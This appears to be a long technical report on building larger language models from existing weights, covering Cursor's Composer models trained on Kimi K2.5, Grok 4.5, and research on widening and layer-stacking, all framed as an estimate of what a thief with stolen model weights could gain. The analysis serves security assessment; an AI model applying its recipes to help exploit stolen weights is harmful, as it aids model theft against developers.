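Cursor tested whether the gains from continued pretraining last through later training. It used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and continued pretraining it with three amounts of compute, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each checkpoint then went through the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning run. Checkpoints with lower loss after fine-tuning reached higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps.

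Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on Cursor's blog, that better base knowledge "reliably" produces a better agent. Three checkpoints of one small model are weak evidence for "reliably." Because the number of steps was fixed, the weaker checkpoints might have caught up with more reinforcement learning.

The finding is consistent with the OLMo-1B experiment in which longer pretraining made a model harder to fine-tune. OLMo's extra tokens were more of the same general text, while Cursor's were mostly code for a model that would next be trained on coding tasks. The data a thief trains on probably matters more here than how long the stolen model has already trained.

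### Reinforcement learning inside the product

In the second stage, the model worked on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. It made several attempts at each task, reading and editing files, running commands and searching the code. Cursor rewarded each attempt for correct, concise and well-written code. The algorithm compared the rewards for attempts at the same task and made the actions in the better attempts more likely. Training updated all of the model's weights and used each task only once.

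This is much harder to engineer than next-token training. Tiny rounding differences between the machines that generate the attempts and the machines that train on them can change which of K2.5's experts the router picks for a token, so the update goes to experts that weren't used to generate the attempt. Cursor recorded the original choices and reused most of them during training. A fast approximation to division also made training break down after about a hundred steps, so Cursor switched to exact division for its 4-bit calculations.

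Cursor had to work these fixes out, partly with Fireworks, and has now published a good deal of what it learned.

Cursor also worked around a shortage of large clusters. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that one cluster did all the training while smaller ones around the world generated the attempts. Each update changed the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent the differences, a few gigabytes at a time, instead of the full trillion-parameter model. A thief without a single huge data center could split the work the same way, but would still need a large cluster for training. Cassano put Cursor's total at tens of thousands of GPUs.

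During reinforcement learning, both the model's average attempt and the best of several attempts at the same task improved. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. If training had only made it more consistent at producing solutions it could already find, the average would have risen towards the best, but the best would have stayed the same.

### What Composer 2 gained

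Cursor tested the finished model on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its engineers' sessions, and on two public benchmarks. All the scores below come from Cursor's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor's previous model) | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
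| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2's 25-point gain over K2.5 on CursorBench is the least informative number in the table, because Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness that CursorBench uses. Compared with the K2.5 scores Moonshot reported, Composer 2 gained less than a point on SWE-bench Multilingual (from 73.0) and 11 points on Terminal-Bench (from 50.8). The Terminal-Bench gain is the best evidence that the model itself became stronger.

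Cursor did not run Composer 2's reinforcement learning on an unmodified K2.5, so the gain from continued pretraining can't be separated from the gain from later training. The gains are also narrow. Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and said Cursor wanted to fill all of it with software engineering. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5, the next version, as accepting only text, although K2.5 also reads images. Cursor has published no scores outside coding, so Composer 2 may well be worse than K2.5 at other things. A thief who wanted a better general model would probably need a much broader mix of data.

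### Composer 2.5: the same weights again

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. The company names K2.5 as the starting checkpoint for both versions, so it probably went back to Moonshot's weights instead of continuing from Composer 2, although the wording allows either. This time it used Muon for continued pretraining. Each Muon step requires a heavy calculation on whole weight matrices, but Cursor got this down to 0.2 seconds per step for the trillion-parameter model by spreading the experts' matrices over many GPUs. It published no comparison between the Muon and AdamW runs, so it is unclear how much the choice of optimizer mattered.

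More of the effort went into reinforcement learning. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. For some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Cursor also began giving feedback at the point of a mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the reminder as it had with it.

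Cursor's product page reports that Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, in which Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a combined index of coding-agent tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at their highest settings. Cursor therefore came within a few points of the leading closed coding agents of the time by starting from weights that Moonshot had released for free.

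### How much of the compute came from Kimi

Soon after Composer 2 launched, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind it came from the base. eWeek reports this as a quarter of the compute behind the final model, with Cursor's own training making up the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would mean Cursor used three times as much compute on continued pretraining as Moonshot used on both of its runs. That is hard to reconcile with Cassano's description of the continued pretraining as nearly on the scale of a pretraining run, so eWeek's version is much more likely to be right.

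For Composer 2.5, the corresponding figure is 85%. Cursor writes on its product page that this share of the compute "goes into additional training and RL" (reinforcement learning), so it covers both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't split the 85% any further. Moonshot's work accounts for the remaining 15%.

If Cursor counted K2.5's compute the same way both times, the compute Cursor added rose from three times the base model's for Composer 2 to about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5.

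These shares are more reliable than any FLOP total derived from them, because Cursor may have measured GPU hours instead of operations, or used a different estimate of how much compute Moonshot used. Moonshot's two pretraining runs took about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP together. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Cursor used another 18 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for next-token training on more than 90 trillion tokens, or six times the length of either Moonshot run. Reinforcement learning could account for much of this, since the model has to generate text as well as train on it.

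The shares set an upper limit on how much compute the weights saved. Making Composer 2 without K2.5, using Moonshot's recipe for the first part and Cursor's for the rest, would have taken all of the total compute, and Cursor used three-quarters of it. The free weights therefore saved Cursor about 25% of the compute for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. A thief who did the same with stolen weights would save no more than that, because published weights are also free.

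The weights provided more than compute. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked why Cursor hadn't pretrained its own model, Cassano answered that learning to do pretraining first, then continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning would have taken a very long time. Starting from K2.5 let the company work in the opposite order and get a useful model to its customers quickly. For a thief with limited experience of large pretraining runs, that shortcut could be worth more than the 25%.

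### Training from scratch: Grok 4.5

When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was already training "a significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times the total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026) and has replaced the Cursor name with Grok Build, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

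The larger model was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which the two companies released on July 8, 2026. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes a new pretrained mixture-of-experts model, the first Cursor had trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had told customers about a model trained from scratch in SpaceXAI's Colossus data center, and 鲍's *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5* linked that model to the July launch. Cursor did not repeat the tenfold figure in its launch announcements, so this identification is based on the timing and the description.

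SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) gives these scores, in percent, against two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0, each model in its maker's harness | 62.0 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, all models in one outside harness | 53 | 59 | 67 | 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
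| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 |

Grok 4.5 was competitive but did not lead. It beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE when each model used its own maker's harness, but lost to it when an outside firm ran all four models in the same harness on the later version of the test. Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.5 fourth on its general index, with a score of 54, according to NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*.

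Neither company's announcement of Grok 4.5 has a clean comparison with Composer 2.5. The two models' Terminal-Bench scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the company left out CursorBench because a copy of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data. So it is unclear how much of Grok 4.5's standing came from training from scratch and how much from a larger model, broader data and far more compute.

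Cursor has not directly said why it left the Kimi base. The closest it has come is Cassano's remark that he hoped later versions would use the company's own model, and Robinson had promised full pretraining in the future. When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, it also wrote that a lack of compute had been holding back its training. K2.5 looks like a stopgap that Cursor used until it had the compute and experience to do without it.

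K2.5 accounted for 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, so it would have accounted for about 1.5% of a run with ten times the compute. That saving would hardly justify building a larger model around weights of the wrong shape.

Cursor still used continued pretraining. Once the new base model was ready, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained it further on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including records of developers working with AI agents. The main change was that they now owned the starting weights. Cursor also promised more models of Composer 2.5's size, but didn't say whose weights they would start from.

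## Widening a trained model: the Freiburg growth experiments

A thief who wants a successor larger than the stolen model has to fit the old weights into bigger matrices. One way is to widen the model by giving each layer more neurons. Mallik and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Freiburg, tested this using only a model's weights and its original dataset, though a thief might not have the dataset. In their experiments, widening helped most when the model roughly doubled in size and then trained for a fairly short time.

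### What doubling a model means

In a dense model, most weights sit in matrices whose rows and columns both grow with the width. Making the model 1.4 times as wide therefore roughly doubles its parameters, and making it twice as wide quadruples them. The vocabulary tables grow in only one dimension, so a small model must be widened slightly more to double its parameters. The Freiburg group went from 610 million to 1.2 billion parameters by making the model 1.5 times as wide, from 2,048 to 3,072.

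Growing Kimi K2 into K3 would multiply total parameters by about 2.7 and active parameters by about 3.2. But the main width stayed the same, and the growth came from more layers and more experts.

### Copying neurons

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced the usual way to widen a network, in work on image classifiers at Google. The method copies some of the neurons in a layer, then divides each copied neuron's outgoing weights by the number of copies. Two copies that each pass on half the signal have the same effect as the original, so the wider network gives the same output as the old one for every input. Liew and Kato write this condition, function preservation, as F(x) = G(F)(x) for all x, where F is the old network and G is the growth operation.

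Take a 2×2 weight matrix:

```
 0.6   -0.2
 0.1    0.5
```

The input (2, 1) gives the output (1.0, 0.7). To double the width, copy every row and every column, then halve all the weights, because each input now arrives twice:

```
 0.30   0.30  -0.10  -0.10
 0.30   0.30  -0.10  -0.10
 0.05   0.05   0.25   0.25
 0.05   0.05   0.25   0.25
```

The input is now (2, 2, 1, 1) and the output is (1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.7). The layer computes the same thing as before, with every number repeated.

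The repetition is also the method's weakness. Identical neurons produce identical signals and receive identical gradients, so they never learn anything different from each other. *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the learning rates and the optimizer's internal state are rescaled to match, a network widened by exact copying follows the same path through training as the small one would have, so it uses four times the compute and performs no better.

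Chen and colleagues knew about the problem and recommended adding a little random noise to all but the first copy of each neuron. They thought the noise was unnecessary if training already included some randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *SPARKLING* that Muon, a newer optimizer, also keeps exact copies identical, so using it doesn't remove the need for noise.

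In the original experiment, Chen and colleagues widened a classifier whose main layers had about 30% of the usual parameters. The widened network matched the accuracy of a full-sized network trained from scratch, in less time. They concluded that starting from a smaller model's function does not reduce final accuracy. The Freiburg results for language models are less favourable.

### Shrink, pad with zeros, add noise

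Mallik and colleagues wanted a simpler rule that treats every weight matrix the same way and doesn't need special handling for each new architecture. They adapted shrink-and-perturb, the method that Ash and Adams used to restore plasticity in image classifiers, and called their version shrink-zero-perturb:

new weights = 0.4 × (old weights padded with zeros) + noise

The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 1/√width. For the 2×2 matrix above, padding with zeros and multiplying by 0.4 gives:

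```
 0.24  -0.08   0      0
 0.04   0.20   0      0
 0      0      0      0
 0      0      0      0
```

At a width of 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. One possible draw would turn the matrix into this:

```
 0.55  -0.50   0.12   0.65
-0.04   0.47  -0.55   0.19
 0.44  -0.16   0.38  -0.71
-0.60   0.23   0.05   0.49
```

If the two new inputs are still zero, the input (2, 1, 0, 0) now gives (0.60, 0.39, 0.72, −0.97), which does not preserve the old output of (1.0, 0.7). A matrix this small exaggerates the change, because at a width of 3,072 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Random noise also partly cancels out across thousands of inputs, while trained weights add up in consistent directions. Still, the method deliberately does not preserve the original model's function.

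Padding with zeros keeps the old network intact inside the new one. In a simple network without normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, it preserves the function exactly. But with zero padding alone, the new neurons can't learn, because they output zero and nothing downstream depends on them, so their gradients are also zero.

Noise gives the new neurons an initial signal and makes them differ from one another. When Mallik and colleagues grew a 32-million-parameter model to 286 million, the final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with noise of just 0.0001, and 2.46 with the default amount. Adding some noise therefore mattered far more than getting the amount right.

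Shrinking the old weights stops the old neurons from dominating. A trained network's signals are much stronger than the noise, and training mostly adjusts whatever already has the most influence. Multiplying the old weights by 0.4 makes the new neurons' signals about 2.5 times stronger by comparison. Of the multipliers the group tried, values between 0.2 and 0.4 usually worked best, because the old solution still dominated at values close to 1 and little of it was left at values close to 0.

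### The experiments

The group trained GPT-2-style language models, which have an older dense design, at sizes from 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. All had eight layers and differed only in width. The group trained each model on SlimPajama for 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. They widened models by shrink-zero-perturb or by copying, and compared them with models of the same size trained from scratch.

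A badly chosen learning rate on one side can easily spoil a comparison like this. Tuning every large run separately would have taken too much compute, so Mallik and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size on models of 14, 32 and 77 million parameters, then adjusted them for larger models using a set of width-scaling rules called μP. With an optimizer like AdamW, these rules make the learning rate for the main matrices inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.005 at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0004 at a width of 3,072.

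They checked the rules on networks small enough to try 216 combinations of settings per case, trained on an artificial regression task. The scaled settings came close to the best combination for both warm starts and training from scratch. Reusing the small model's settings unchanged worked worse the more the network grew. The rules are useful to a thief, who couldn't do many trial runs at full size either.

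### Preserving the function turned out to be unnecessary

Shrink-zero-perturb beat copying in the language-model runs, which went up to 610 million parameters for this comparison. To check that the 2015 method wasn't simply too old to be a fair opponent, the group also tested HyperCloning, a newer copying method designed for transformers. They compared losses after equal amounts of compute. These are the results for growth from 77 to 287 million parameters:

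| Compute (FLOP) | HyperCloning | Shrink-zero-perturb |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^16 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| 1.6 × 10^17 | 2.81 | 2.02 |
| 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| 9.1 × 10^18 | 1.69 | 1.67 |

The method that damages the old model's answers was ahead throughout, but by the end the gap was small. Yu and colleagues similarly found that in mixture-of-experts models, the size of the jump in loss at the moment of growth doesn't predict the final loss. A thief therefore has little reason to use a growth method that keeps the stolen model working at every moment, and can use a simple rule that doesn't depend on the details of the model's architecture.

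The benchmark scores are much weaker evidence than the loss. The 1.2-billion-parameter model grown from 610 million beat the same-sized model trained from scratch on all six tests, for example by 26.4% to 26.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 53.0% to 51.0% on WinoGrande. But guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 50% on WinoGrande. Both models were at or near chance on every test except PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the grown model led by 64.6% to 60.2%. Mallik and colleagues call the scores a sanity check.

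### A limit on growth

The advantage of a warm start shrinks as the growth factor rises, because the old weights fill a smaller part of the new model. About half of the larger model's weights are inherited at a growth factor of 2, and about a tenth at 10. The group also tracked how the weights changed during training and found that models that had grown more behaved more like models trained from scratch.

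To find the limit, Mallik and colleagues fixed the size of the larger model and grew it from several smaller ones. For each amount of compute, they fitted a curve through the resulting losses and found the growth factor at which the warm start did no better than training from scratch. They repeated each fit 1,000 times on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. For a model of 287 million parameters with a full budget of 20 tokens per parameter, the limits were:

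| Compute used so far (FLOP) | Shrink-zero-perturb | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^18 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 7.6 ± 0.6 |
| 4.0 × 10^18 | 7.6 ± 1.1 | 3.7 ± 0.04 |
| 6.4 × 10^18 | 6.0 ± 1.4 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| 9.9 × 10^18 (end of run) | 4.2 ± 2.2 | 1.0 ± 0.02 |

Early in training, even a model twelve times smaller was a useful starting point. By the end, the limit had fallen to about four times, and copying no longer helped at any growth factor. The best fit put the final limit for shrink-zero-perturb at 4.6, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could be 2 or 6.

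On this evidence, a thief who wanted a model ten times larger would be better off training from scratch. The group recommends doubling as the safest choice when there is only one chance to train. Growth on the scale of K2 to K3 would fall between the recommended factor and the estimated limit, though that limit may not apply to mixtures of experts.

Mallik and colleagues recommend doubling over less growth, but acknowledge a flaw in this recommendation. Their curves treat a growth factor of 1 as training from scratch, whereas for someone who already has a checkpoint it would mean training the same model further, which they did not include. They also had few measurements between 1 and 2. The fitted best growth factor of about 2 could therefore be partly an artefact, and continued pretraining might beat doubling in some cases.

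Ma and colleagues widen a model by copying its weights and adding noise. Without the noise, this is the same as continuing to train the small model. In every experiment, the loss was lowest with some noise, which suggests that widening worked better than continuing to train the small model.

As the opening section explained, counting the compute used to train the starting model lowers the limit to 1. The drop is surprisingly sudden, from 3.97 at 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP to 1.00 at 8.7 × 10^18. Some of it is probably due to the learning rate, which the group lowers over the last 20% of each run, starting at about 7.9 × 10^18. With the starting model's compute counted, a widened model would still be at its full learning rate when the model trained from scratch began to benefit from the lower one. The thief's comparison leaves out that compute, so it avoids the problem.

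### How long the larger model trains

A warm start gives the larger model a head start, which matters less the longer the model trains. Mallik and colleagues fitted the scaling-law formula from the opening section separately to models trained from scratch and to models that had roughly doubled in size through shrink-zero-perturb:

- From scratch: L = 1.395 + 18,807/N^0.629 + 96/D^0.267
- Warm start: L = 1.278 + 1,038/N^0.439 + 68/D^0.257

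N is the number of parameters in the larger model and D the number of tokens it trains on. The formulas give the following leads for the warm start, with negative numbers meaning that training from scratch wins:

| Size of larger model | Lead at 20 tokens per parameter | Lead at 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 0.005 | −0.019 |
| 77 million | 0.007 | −0.011 |
| 134 million | 0.017 | 0.002 |
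| 286 million | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.063 | 0.055 |

More training reduces the warm start's lead at every size and reverses it at the two smallest. The crossover is at roughly 26 tokens per parameter for the 32-million-parameter model and 34 for the 77-million-parameter model. Mallik and colleagues advise warm-starting at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. For copying, the fitted formula predicts that the warm start wins only in a small region.

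I would not trust the table where it shows the warm start's lead growing with model size and, for the largest models, barely shrinking with longer training, a pattern that would favor a thief. The first number in each formula is the loss that no amount of size or training removes, and it should be the same however the model's weights began. The fits put it at 1.395 from scratch and 1.278 for the warm start, a difference that probably comes from fitting five constants to a narrow range of runs. None of the runs went past 30 tokens per parameter, so the whole right-hand column is extrapolation.

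The implied compute savings are also too large to believe, though the direction of the results is plausible. By these formulas, a 286-million-parameter model trained from scratch would need about 35 tokens per parameter to match a warm start at 20, so the warm start would save about 43% of the compute. But if the starting model had itself trained at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have used only about 22% as much compute as the larger run. The warm start would then save several times the compute used to train the starting model. For the 1.2-billion model, the implied saving is over 80%, based on a single pair of runs at that size.

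Developers usually train dense models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, and a warm start would help a thief least in that range. K2 is a mixture of experts, and its training run falls within the favourable range if total parameters are the right measure, but far outside it if only active parameters count.

### Rival results

The Freiburg group's earlier paper, *Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models* (2024), reported more optimistic results, with faster training even from a much smaller starting model and possibly better final performance. The 2026 experiments showed that this claim has limits.

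*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) had already found little benefit from widening. It compared models grown from 400 million parameters to 1.1 billion with a model trained from scratch, counting the compute used to train the starting model. The best of four widening methods was 0.7% slower than training from scratch, and the worst was 17.9% slower. Adding layers instead made training 49.1% faster. Each larger model trained on 97.5 billion tokens, or nearly 90 per parameter, so the poor results for widening fit the Freiburg finding that long training removes its advantage. Someone who stole the starting model would get a slightly better result, because they would not have used compute to train it.

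Ma and colleagues got better results from copying by choosing the noise and learning rate more carefully. They doubled the width of a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, which nearly quadrupled its parameters, and trained it on web text. The widened model learned faster than one trained from scratch and ended with a lower loss on both training text and unseen text. The group did not count the compute used to train the starting model, which someone who stole the weights would not have to supply either. They chose the noise and learning rate on a model a tenth as wide, where each trial took 48 times less compute, then used the same settings on the large one. Their method assumes access to the optimizer's state.

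They also criticised the Freiburg group's 2024 method, arguing that padding with zeros produces starting weights that break the assumptions behind the width-scaling rules, so there is no reason to expect settings chosen on a small model to carry over. In the Freiburg group's 2026 regression tests, scaled settings did come close to the best available, which partly answers the criticism. The theoretical objection still stands, and nobody has tested it on a very large model.

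Unlu had asked a related question in Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*.

He widened a model of 8.5 million parameters to twice its width in several ways and trained each version for 16 or 128 more steps on simple children's stories. Exact copying did best in every 16-step test and in all three 128-step tests in which he shuffled the data and used dropout. Without that randomness, the version that did best at 128 steps kept the old model in one part of the network and left the new neurons inactive at first. This fits Chen and colleagues' remark that dropout can serve the same purpose as noise. Large pretraining runs usually don't use dropout, so the tests without it are more relevant to a thief.

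The winning methods in Unlu's tests mostly led by small margins at 128 steps, about 0.005 in average loss in two of the three cases, and 128 steps is a tiny fraction of a real training run. His more practical finding is that the loss just after growth is a poor way to choose between methods. Running a short trial of each candidate and measuring how far its predictions had drifted from the old model's identified the best or nearly the best option every time.

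The result closest to a frontier model comes from Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University, who widened mixture-of-experts models. They started with a model that had 2.56 billion total parameters and 450 million active ones. After 100 billion tokens, they doubled the width of the experts, the main layers, or both, then trained on another 100 billion. Their comparison models were the larger size from the start and trained on all 200 billion tokens.

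| What doubled | Compute saved | Final loss, widened / from scratch | Average benchmark score, widened / from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 2.315 / 2.310 | 60.3 / 59.6 |
| Main layers | 25% | 2.293 / 2.280 | 61.1 / 60.5 |
| Both | 35% | 2.242 / 2.223 | 62.6 / 60.9 |

The widened models ended with slightly higher loss but better average scores. In each case, a single arithmetic test accounted for more than half of the lead in scores, so the loss is probably the better guide to model quality. The savings already account for the compute spent on the small model. Without that compute, each widened run took half the compute of its counterpart, so a thief who had stolen the small model would save half.

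A thief would probably be in a different position. Yu and colleagues widened their models halfway through training, when the learning rate was still fairly high, while a stolen model has usually finished training. Their method also keeps the optimizer's state for the old neurons and resets it for the new ones, so the copies don't stay identical. When they reset the state for all the neurons, as a thief would have to, exact copies stayed identical and the model did worse. A thief could instead fill the new positions with random numbers and scale down the weights to keep each layer's signals at their usual strength, which means dividing by about 1.4 when a layer's inputs double. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this worked better than plain copying but not as well as their full method.

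### How far the results carry over

The largest Freiburg run used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train K2. The group notes that its results agree with earlier ones on models with more than a billion parameters, but those models are still far short of a trillion.

The starting models were also lightly trained, on tens of tokens per parameter, while a stolen dense model could have been trained on hundreds or thousands and lost some of its plasticity. The shrinking step was designed to restore plasticity, so it might help, but Mallik and colleagues didn't test it on a heavily trained model.

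The growth factors are also distorted in the smallest models. Judging by the parameter counts, the vocabulary tables probably account for nearly 90% of the 14-million-parameter model. Doubling its width multiplies the total by only 2.3, although the matrices inside its layers quadruple in size. In a trillion-parameter model the tables are negligible, so a growth factor of 2.3 would require much less widening.

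The older architecture is probably a smaller problem. The group repeated the comparison on models built like Meta's Llama, and the warm-started models again learned faster early in training at every size tested. They did not test mixtures of experts, which a developer can also grow by adding experts without widening the layers.

Researchers know less about widening than about adding layers. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026), a study of function-preserving growth in depth, lists widening and growth that changes the model's function as open questions.

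## Adding layers to a trained model: SOLAR 10.7B and Tele-FLM-1T

Adding layers is simpler than widening because each new layer can have the same shape as the old ones, so no matrix has to be resized. Someone with stolen weights could build a deeper model with a short script that copies the weights of existing layers, and nearly all the expense would come from the training afterwards.

Several companies have done this with other companies' models since 2023, so their position is similar to that of someone who has stolen a model's weights. Almost none of them also trained a model of the same size from scratch for comparison, and most experiments that include such a run are much smaller.

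### Copied layers and layers that do nothing

Each layer of a transformer reads a running signal x, works out a correction f(x) and adds it:

output = x + f(x)

The signal passes through every layer, so a new layer adds to it without blocking it.

One way to add layers is to copy trained ones. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, compared several ways to arrange the copies. To go from three layers to six, a developer can repeat the whole stack (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or repeat each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). These performed almost identically in Bu's tests, and both beat repeating only the last layer. Copied layers correct the signal a second time, which makes the model's predictions worse until further training repairs them.

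A developer can also preserve the old model's function by inserting layers for which f(x) is zero at the start. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) places such a layer after every original one. Before attention and before the feed-forward block, a layer normalizes its input, then multiplies it by learned scales and adds learned offsets. The paper sets those scales and offsets to zero in the new layers, along with the offsets in the later matrices, so f(x) is zero. It does not set the main weight matrices to zero, so the new layers can start learning. Bu warns that setting every weight in a new layer to zero would stop it from learning, just as zero padding without noise does in widening.

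### SOLAR 10.7B

The best-known case of copying layers is *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), from the South Korean company Upstage. Upstage started with Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model by the French company Mistral AI. It made two copies, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined the remainders into a 48-layer model, a growth factor of about 1.5. Layers 1 to 24 come first, followed by layers 9 to 32, so the 16 middle layers appear twice.

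Kim's team cut layers to reduce the mismatch where the two copies of the model join. In a plain double stack, the output of layer 32, which is nearly ready to become a prediction, would go into a copy of layer 1, which was trained on barely processed words. After the cut, layer 24 feeds layer 9, a jump of 15 places instead of 31. The team thought continued pretraining would repair a smaller jump more easily, and the model did recover quickly. They didn't test other cuts because continued pretraining took too much time and money. They chose 48 layers to suit their hardware.

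These are the scores for the two pretrained models, before any instruction training:

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | SOLAR 10.7B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 59.98 | 61.95 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 83.31 | 84.60 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.16 | 65.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.15 | 45.04 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 78.37 | 83.66 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 37.83 | 55.50 |
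| Average | 60.97 | 66.04 |

SOLAR also scored slightly higher than Qwen 14B, a larger model, which averaged 65.86. But GSM8K accounts for nearly 60% of SOLAR's gain over Mistral, and the other five scores rose by only 2.6 points on average. Arithmetic scores depend heavily on the choice of training data, so some of the gain could have come from the new text rather than the new layers. Training the original 32-layer Mistral on the same text would have separated the two effects, but Upstage published no such run. It also didn't publish a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, or the token count or cost of the continued pretraining. SOLAR therefore shows that a company can improve someone else's model while making it deeper, but not how much compute this saves.

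In 2024, Upstage used an "enhanced version" of the method to grow another model, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, from 14 billion parameters to 22 billion, according to the company's *Solar Pro Preview* page. Upstage then moved to a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), it said it expected to grow that model to about 200 billion parameters by adding layers.

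The successor, Solar Open 2, has 250 billion parameters and a new mix of attention types that handles much longer inputs. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage kept only a "skeleton" of 5.69 billion parameters, about 2% of the new model, and learned everything else through full pretraining. Upstage had more practice at stacking layers than almost anyone and owned all the weights, yet it gave up nearly all of them to get a better design.

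### Others who stacked

*XMainframe* (2024) applies the same recipe to DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a 30-layer programming model. The XMainframe developers cut six layers from each copy to make a 48-layer model with 10.5 billion parameters, then trained it on material about mainframe computers.

The software company ServiceNow was in a position even closer to that of someone with stolen weights, because it started from a model whose training data Mistral AI hadn't released. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes how ServiceNow expanded that model, the 12-billion-parameter base model Mistral-Nemo, to 15 billion parameters by duplicating some of the middle layers. Copying layers gave a lower starting loss than averaging neighbouring ones. ServiceNow postponed widening the feed-forward blocks because doing so was "highly unstable" at the start.

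ServiceNow then trained the larger model on 100 billion tokens, half from an open text collection that stood in for Mistral's missing data and half from new sources. The grown model beat Mistral-Nemo on 11 of 12 benchmarks. Between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, its GSM8K score rose from 75% to 85% and its MMLU score from 68% to 72%. ServiceNow says it used less than 20% of the compute of a run from scratch, but it doesn't describe such a run. The percentage implies a comparison with at least 500 billion tokens, or 33 per parameter, and the saving would be smaller against a shorter run. Like Upstage, ServiceNow published no result for the original 12-billion-parameter model trained on the same new text.

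The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made Falcon3-10B by adding layers to its own 7-billion-parameter model. It pretrained the smaller model on 14 trillion tokens, duplicated layers it considered redundant, and trained the resulting 40-layer model on 2 trillion more, according to Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024) page. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the first run took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the second about 1.2 × 10^23. Anyone who had stolen the 7-billion-parameter model could have made the larger one with about a sixth of the total compute.

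Technology Innovation Institute's model card, *Falcon3-10B-Base* (2024), compares Falcon3-10B only with other companies' models. Falcon3-10B scored 73.1 on MMLU, against 68.8 for Mistral-Nemo and 70.8 for Google's Gemma2-9B. It was far ahead in mathematics but behind both on PIQA. The card has no scores for the 7-billion-parameter starting model or for a 10-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, so a reader can't tell what the extra layers contributed.

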